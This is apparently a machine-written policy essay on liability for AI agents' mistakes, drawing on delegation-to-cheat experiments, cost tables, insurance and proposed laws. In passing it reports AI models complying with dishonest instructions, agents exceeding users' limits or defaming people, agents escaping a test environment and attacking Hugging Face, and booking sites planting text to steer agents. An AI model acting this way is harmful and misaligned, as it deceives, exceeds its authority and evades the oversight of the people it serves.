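Delegation was three times as common when players could punish as when they couldn't. This suggests that avoiding punishment explained about two-thirds of the delegation in the version with punishment.

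Delegating the choice to B was also profitable for A. About 40% of the Bs who received the choice picked the unfair split, so A earned an average of 6.6 points before punishment by delegating (0.4 × 9 + 0.6 × 5), compared with 9 by choosing the unfair split directly. After punishment, A earned the most by delegating, so the punishment for choosing the unfair split directly must have averaged more than 2.4 points. In a version with ten rounds, players delegated more as the rounds went on, and the punishers did not become harsher towards those who did.

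In another version, which is closer to launching software, A could pass the choice to a computerised die that picked the unfair split 40% of the time. A still escaped some of the punishment, but less than by delegating to a person. An AI agent probably falls somewhere between B and the die, since it responds to reasons, unlike the die, but can't lose money or feel ashamed. If people treat it like B, they may direct their anger at something that can't answer for the harm and punish the delegator too little.

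The study shows that people use delegation to avoid blame. It measured punishment and choices, not guilt, so it can't show that the As felt less responsible. It also doesn't prove that the As deserved to escape punishment, since the punishers may have judged badly. An A who delegates in the hope that B will be unfair controls that decision and can easily foresee the result, so A would be responsible under tracing.

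Bartling and Fischbacher also tested a measure of responsibility based on how much each player's action had affected the probability of the unfair split. It predicted punishment better than measures based on dislike of inequality or on returning kindness and unkindness. A similar measure would suit people who launch agents. A restaurant owner who tells an agent to "hit back" at critics raises the chance of a false accusation much more than one who asks for polite replies, and should bear more responsibility. This difference doesn't matter under the strict version, but it can under the presumption version if the wording of the instruction counts as evidence of who was at fault.

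### Getting a machine to cheat without asking

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) studied people who could earn more if a machine cheated for them. In one task, the machine reported the result of a die roll, and participants could earn more if it reported a higher number than the real one. Some gave the machine explicit rules for what to report. Others chose honest or biased examples for it to learn from, or set a general goal that put more weight on honesty or on profit.

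Participants asked for more cheating when they could use examples or goals, because they could then encourage dishonesty without saying exactly what the machine should do. The study's preprint, *Experimental evidence that delegating to intelligent machines can increase dishonest behaviour*, reports the same effects whether participants chose to delegate or had to. This makes it less likely that dishonest people had simply chosen to use the machine, and suggests that being able to give a vague instruction changed how people behaved.

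Scientific American's *People Are More Likely to Cheat When They Use AI* (2025) describes a participant who told the machine to do what it thought was right, but added, "if I could earn a bit more I would not be too sad". This person knew what they would gain from a false report and chose words that made one more likely. They may have felt less responsible than someone who typed in a false number, although how much cheating people request is only indirect evidence of how they feel. They don't seem to me to deserve much less blame, because they had control and foresight when they gave the instruction.

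Köbis and colleagues also had people write instructions in ordinary language for language models and for human helpers. The machines were far more likely than the humans to carry out fully dishonest instructions, though participants did not always ask the machines for more cheating. Explicit prohibitions written for the task reduced this compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. A human assistant may refuse a dishonest order, so someone who knows that an agent will probably obey has more control over the result. That makes the delegator more responsible for a dishonest request, although the agent's provider shares responsibility if its safeguards are weak.

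These results are awkward for the scope version when it relies only on the literal instruction, because the participant who asked the machine to do the right thing could claim that cheating was outside the scope. A court or an arbitrator would have to read the whole message and consider what its author hoped to gain. *Closing the Responsibility Gap* proposes a similar approach for cases where nobody seems responsible, giving weight to the control people had earlier and the personal benefits they expected.

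Most vague instructions are innocent. Geoffrey Fowler had nothing to gain from paying $31 for eggs, so nobody would read his request as a hint to spend that much. Under the presumption version, the participant who wanted "a bit more" would find it much harder than Fowler to explain why someone else was at fault.

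## Who else should answer, and how could the loss be divided?

Even an innocent request can lead to an unexpected bill. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026), an American law firm, gives the example of a user who asks an agent to "book a good hotel in New York" and gets a much more expensive room than they had in mind. Suppose a traveller expects to pay about $250 a night for two nights, and the agent makes a nonrefundable booking at $450 a night, $400 more than she expected in total. The booking would be overreach if she had typed "no more than $250 a night", but if she typed only "a good hotel", it is hard to say that the agent exceeded its instructions.

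The hotel can probably hold her to the booking in both cases, because the order looked ordinary. Whether she can pass the $400 on to somebody else is a separate question.

### Four other places to put the loss

One option is to make the provider pay when its agent exceeds the user's instructions. If the agent ignored her $250 limit, the provider would refund the $400. OpenAI admitted that its agent had made a mistake with Geoffrey Fowler's eggs, and under this rule he could also have claimed the money from OpenAI.

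The model's developer could answer for defects in the model. Suppose a travel firm built its booking agent on another company's model, and the model tends to lose track of price limits in long conversations. The travel firm can add a check, but only the developer can retrain the model. A traveller whose booking exceeds her limit has no way of knowing which company was at fault. In a model bill for US states, the Future of Life Institute (2026), which campaigns on risks from advanced AI, proposes treating frontier models (the most capable ones) as products and their developers as manufacturers, unless someone else has substantially altered the model. The bill would also allow joint and several liability, so an injured person could collect the full amount from any one of the companies responsible.

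A platform, such as the booking site, could answer for its own conduct. It should pay if it received her limit and took the order anyway, or if it planted text on the page to steer agents towards expensive rooms. If it did neither, it has a good defence. The banks that changed their terms in November can offer a similar defence, because they didn't choose the customer's agent and can't see its instructions.

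Insurance could spread the loss, so that every user pays a few cents and the unlucky traveller gets her $400 back. This works even if nobody is at fault. But someone has to buy the policy, and its price depends on how often agents overreach, so it still matters who can make them overreach less.

### Who can prevent the loss most cheaply?

The standard economic answer, which the legal scholar Guido Calabresi gave in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), is that the law should place a loss on whoever can avoid it at the lowest cost. That party will then take precautions whenever they cost less than the harm they prevent.

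Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent overreaches once in every 500 tasks and that each overreach costs $400, so the average loss is $0.80 a task. The user can check the agent's work before it becomes final, which takes $1.50 worth of time and halves the risk. The provider can run an automatic check, which costs $0.05 and cuts the risk by three quarters.

| Who checks | Cost of checking | Average loss that remains | Total per task |
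|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $0 | $0.80 | $0.80 |
| The user | $1.50 | $0.40 | $1.90 |
| The provider | $0.05 | $0.20 | $0.25 |
| Both | $1.55 | $0.10 | $1.65 |

The last row assumes that the user catches half of what the provider misses.

If users bear the loss, a sensible user won't check, because checking costs $1.50 per task and saves only $0.40. The provider has little reason to check either, apart from its reputation, so the loss stays at $0.80 per task. If the provider bears the loss, it will spend $0.05 per task to save $0.60. Over a million tasks, the number of overreaches falls from 2,000 to 500, and the total cost falls from $800,000 to $250,000.

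In theory, users who bore the loss could pay the provider five cents a task to run the check, and both sides would gain. But users can't easily tell whether a provider runs the check or how well it works. Published rates of overreach would help people choose a safer agent.

If the provider in the example had to pay only when it skipped the check, it would still run the check, and the total would still be $0.25 per task. So the example doesn't prove that the provider should pay for every overreach. The choice of rule changes who bears the remaining $0.20, an average that in practice means a $400 loss on one task in every 2,000. There is a good case for having the provider bear it, because it can spread the loss over all its users and the traveller wouldn't have to prove what the provider's software did. The provider would also have a reason to look for a better check.

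Users' checks may be less effective in practice than in this example. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught far fewer of the planted commands than the company's automatic system did.

If the provider already runs its check, a user's check is worth doing once an overreach would cost more than $6,000. Someone who asks an agent to arrange a $10,000 family trip should probably look at the itinerary, whoever would be liable for an overreach.

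### When only the traveller knows what she wants

The provider checks the booking against the instruction. If the instruction was only "a good hotel", it set no price limit, so a $450 room passes.

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that misunderstandings of this kind also cost $400 and happen once in 500 tasks, an average of $0.80 per task. The provider's check now adds five cents and prevents nothing, so the total is $0.85. Reviewing the finished booking still costs the traveller $1.50 and saves $0.40. Stating her budget at the start is cheaper. If that takes ten cents' worth of her time and prevents three quarters of the misunderstandings, the total falls to $0.30. She is now the cheapest avoider, but she has a financial reason to state her budget only if she bears some of the loss.

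But she may not notice that she left out the price. A provider that handles thousands of hotel bookings will know that people forget to give one, and its agent can ask, "What is the most you want to pay?" If asking costs the provider one cent and answering costs her ten, the question costs $0.11 in total and saves $0.60.

So the traveller can most easily supply the missing information, but the provider may be best placed to make sure the agent asks for it. A sensible rule would make the provider pay if its agent made an expensive, irreversible choice without asking about an obvious gap in her instructions. The traveller would pay if the agent asked and she gave the wrong figure or told it to decide for itself.

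The provider shouldn't have to ask about everything, because people stop reading requests when they get too many. At these prices, a question is worth asking when the average loss from a misunderstanding is more than about 15 cents a task. The hotel qualifies because its average loss is 80 cents. A shirt that might cost $15 too much once in 500 purchases doesn't, because the average loss is three cents.

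### Dividing responsibility by control

*Delegation Rights* proposes dividing responsibility on a similar principle, that it should fall on whoever is best placed to prevent, monitor or control a risk. The paper is mainly about whether a platform may refuse a user's agent. It recommends that platforms not be allowed to refuse an agent merely for being automated if the agent is certified as meeting standards for matters such as authorisation, logging and security. In the paper's economic model, the best version of this arrangement did better than giving either platforms or users full control in 13 of 14 variants. The model uses illustrative values, not estimates from real markets, and it doesn't produce a liability rule, so the proposed division of responsibility is a separate suggestion.

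Under that suggestion, the provider answers for actions the user didn't authorise, for unsafe automation under its control, for missing logs and for ignoring a revocation. The platform answers for arbitrarily excluding certified agents and for careless security. If Muse were certified, for example, Amazon would need a documented technical reason to keep it out. The certifier answers for grossly negligent or corrupt reviews. Account holders answer for launching malicious agents, giving fraudulent instructions, using a sound agent to break the law, or knowingly overriding required warnings.

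This works well when the traveller set a $250 limit, because the agent exceeded her authorisation and the provider pays. If she asked only for "a good hotel", neither description fits, because the agent did what she authorised and she did nothing malicious, fraudulent or reckless. The proposal covers disobedient agents and dishonest users much better than it covers honest misunderstandings.

In *Governing AI Agents*, Noam Kolt would compare each party's ability to prevent harm beforehand and its resources to remedy harm afterwards, looking for someone who can do both. Relevant evidence includes who has seen the safety test results, who can change the agent's design or operation, and who has the money. Kolt warns against using blame as the main test, because everyone involved in building and running an agent could point to its autonomy. He also cautions that a test based on control, as in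 the law of agency, could reward inattention.

A large provider does well on every part of Kolt's test, so the test favours holding it responsible when the agent ignores the traveller's limit. The test gives less guidance when one party is best able to prevent the loss and another is best able to bear it. A two-person start-up may be the only company able to fix its agent but have no money to cover the loss, while the bank that processed the payment has plenty of money but no control over the agent. When only the traveller knows her budget, she can prevent the loss, but the provider has the resources to bear it.

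Kolt also questions whether liability should extend only to foreseeable harm, as it usually does in negligence. That limit may not suit agents whose behaviour is highly unpredictable. If a court required the provider to have foreseen the particular mistake, the company with the most erratic agent could have the best defence. The court can avoid this by asking only whether that type of mistake was foreseeable, as with the restaurant owner.

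### What insurance would change

A provider that owed refunds could buy insurance or set money aside. With the invented figures, it would need $0.20 a task to cover claims, plus administrative costs. Insurance matters more for small providers, which might otherwise go out of business before paying. *Delegation Rights* suggests that providers of high-risk agents might have to carry insurance or post a bond before certification.

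Who buys the policy affects the provider's incentive to prevent mistakes. If the traveller's credit card covers agents' mistakes, she gets her $400, but the provider loses nothing and has no reason to improve its software unless the insurer can recover the money from the provider. If the provider buys the policy and the premium rises with its claims, it has a reason to keep running the check.

Agents are also awkward to insure because their mistakes can happen together. A bad model update can affect every customer on the same day, whereas one driver's crash doesn't normally make others crash. With the provider's check, a million tasks lead to about 500 losses, or $200,000. If an update raised the rate to one in 100, the same number of tasks would lead to 10,000 losses, or $4 million. An insurer might cap the payout for each incident or require the provider to test updates on a small group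 first.

An insurer would also have to decide what counts as a mistake. A policy that covers "unauthorised bookings" pays when the agent ignores a $250 limit, but it doesn't settle a dispute over what "a good hotel" means.

### What current law leaves open

California's AB 316 bars defendants from arguing that the AI caused the harm on its own. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or show that someone else was at fault. The statute doesn't create a new claim, so the traveller would need an existing ground for suing, such as negligence or breach of contract. If she sued the provider over her request for "a good hotel", it couldn't use the agent's autonomy as a defence, but it could argue that $450 a night is a fair reading of "good" in New York and that she should have named a price. Ordinary law would govern that argument. AB 316 applies to users as well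 as companies, so an owner whose agent defames a customer can't rely on the agent's autonomy either.

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It makes manufacturers liable for defective products even if they took care, and expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product. If a model was a defective component, its developer can be liable alongside the provider, and neither can exclude this liability in its terms. If a manufacturer doesn't comply with a court order to disclose evidence, the court must presume the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. This presumption would help people whose provider holds the only log of what the agent did.

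The directive doesn't help the traveller, because it covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not purely financial loss. It wouldn't cover a business database like Jason Lemkin's either, since it excludes data used for professional purposes. It could apply if a father asks an agent to "clear out the old photos" and it permanently deletes ten years of family photographs. A product is defective if it doesn't offer the safety that people are entitled to expect, and courts consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it. People will give agents vague instructions, so the father could argue that an agent that deletes files permanently without asking is defective. The manufacturer could reply that he asked it to delete photos, and a court can reduce his compensation if he was partly at fault. The directive doesn't specify how vague an instruction must be for the user to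 be at fault.

American federal law has no equivalent, but the AI AGENT Act (S. 5051) addresses a problem close to the traveller's. Senator Mark Warner introduced the bill on 21 July 2026, and it went to the Senate Commerce Committee. It would require large platforms to admit registered agents that users have authorised. The June discussion draft, the U.S. Senate's *AI AGENT Act of 2026* (2026), sets out several duties those agents would owe their users in return. An agent would have to act with the care of an ordinarily prudent person. It could not benefit itself at the user's expense, cause the user reasonably foreseeable harm, or act against the user's directions or reasonable expectations.

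The draft would also fill two gaps in users' protection. An agent would have to keep real-time records of its actions and give them to the user on request, so a provider could no longer keep the only useful log to itself. The agent also could not pass its authority to another company's agent without the user's express, specific and revocable permission, and the second agent would owe the user the same duties. No contract, terms of service or consent screen could waive these requirements.

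The phrase "reasonable expectations" gives the traveller an argument even though she set no limit. She could say that nobody who asks for "a good hotel" expects to spend $900 on two nights. But the draft has no test for what is reasonable when the user gave no price, and even if her argument succeeded, she might not get her money back. The duties formally fall on the agent, which has no money, and violations count against the provider when they form a "pattern or practice", which one expensive booking does not. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce the duties and count each affected user separately when setting a fine. The draft also orders a group of agencies to propose ways of preventing harm from agents' fraud, misuse or "genuine mistake", but only harm to businesses and the government, not to users.

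Davis Wright Tremaine finds that the bill as introduced doesn't settle when an agent can legally bind its user, or how to divide losses among consumers, sellers, platforms and providers when an authenticated agent acts without authority. The traveller could therefore prove that the agent failed in its duties and still have no clear right to the $400.

The SAFE AI Act targets larger dangers. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs announced its outline on 19 November in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). The outlined bill would require frontier developers to have safety frameworks and report incidents, with civil penalties for violations, and would let states go further. The discussion draft that followed would also make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI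 bills yet* (2026).

That rule is easy to apply when the developer launched the agents itself. According to Davis Wright Tremaine, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that its agents had escaped a testing environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. A follow-up investigation found that about 700 agents had carried out the attack. OpenAI would answer for them as both developer and delegator.

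It is harder to apply when a user's vague instruction contributes to the harm. If a restaurant owner tells an agent to "deal with" a critic and the agent publishes a false accusation, the developer didn't intend the accusation, but the owner may have hoped for something like it. A court would have to decide whether the action was still "unintended" and whether the owner should share the cost. The traveller would probably gain nothing, since the loss fell on the agent's own user.

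Other proposals also focus on developers. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat has floated a draft to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The Future of Life Institute has a second model bill that would make frontier developers strictly liable, exempt end users and the companies that deploy the models, and void contracts that force others to cover a frontier developer's losses. But it applies only to catastrophic harm, so it wouldn't affect a hotel bill.

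### Higher prices, refusals and careless users

Providers that have to pay for overreach will charge more. In the invented example, the price of a task would rise by about $0.25, but users would no longer face an average loss of $0.80. The increase is less fair to someone who uses an agent only to search, since they would be paying for mistakes in other people's hotel bookings. A provider could avoid this by charging for protection as a percentage of each purchase.

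The objection is stronger when the provider can't prevent the loss. If the provider had to refund every traveller who asked for "a good hotel" and was disappointed, it would add $0.80 to the price and just as many travellers would be disappointed. That is a reason to limit its liability to cases where the agent broke an instruction or should have asked about a gap in one.

Small providers and hobbyists would also struggle. The June draft of the AI AGENT Act counts people who run an agent for themselves as providers, so they would have to register with the Federal Trade Commission before using it on a large platform. A rule that shifts losses to the provider wouldn't help them, because they would be claiming against themselves.

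Providers might also refuse useful work. Suppose a provider earns 30 cents from each booking, and a mistake by the agent on a $6,000 trip would lose the full amount. The provider's average liability for that trip is $12, or $3 after its check, so it would refuse the job at the usual price, even though many families would gladly pay the extra $3. Charging by value helps here too, as would a cap on liability that the provider states before the user commits. A provider would also have less reason to refuse a vague request if it could protect itself by asking one clear question about a missing limit. It might ask ten questions to be safe, so the protection should depend on whether the question was useful.

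The law of agency expects more of agents with special skills. Kolt warns that applying that standard to software could discourage well-resourced companies from building specialised agents, and less careful companies might then build them instead. Courts could reduce this risk by basing the standard on the task. An agent that files tax returns should meet the same standard whether its provider markets it as a tax specialist or as a general assistant.

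Finally, users might become careless if somebody else always pays. A fully protected traveller has no financial reason to spend ten cents' worth of effort stating her budget, although doing so would save the provider $0.60 on average. A deductible, the first part of any loss that she must bear herself, would give her a reason. At a rate of one misunderstanding in 500, a $50 deductible is too small, because stating her budget would save her only 7.5 cents on average. A $100 deductible is large enough, because she would save 15 cents.

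A deductible can influence her only if she knows about it and has a rough idea of how likely a loss is, so the agent should mention it when it asks for her budget. The deductible should not apply when she gave a clear limit and the agent broke it. She has already taken the easy precaution in that case, and charging her $100 would only weaken the provider's reason to run its check.
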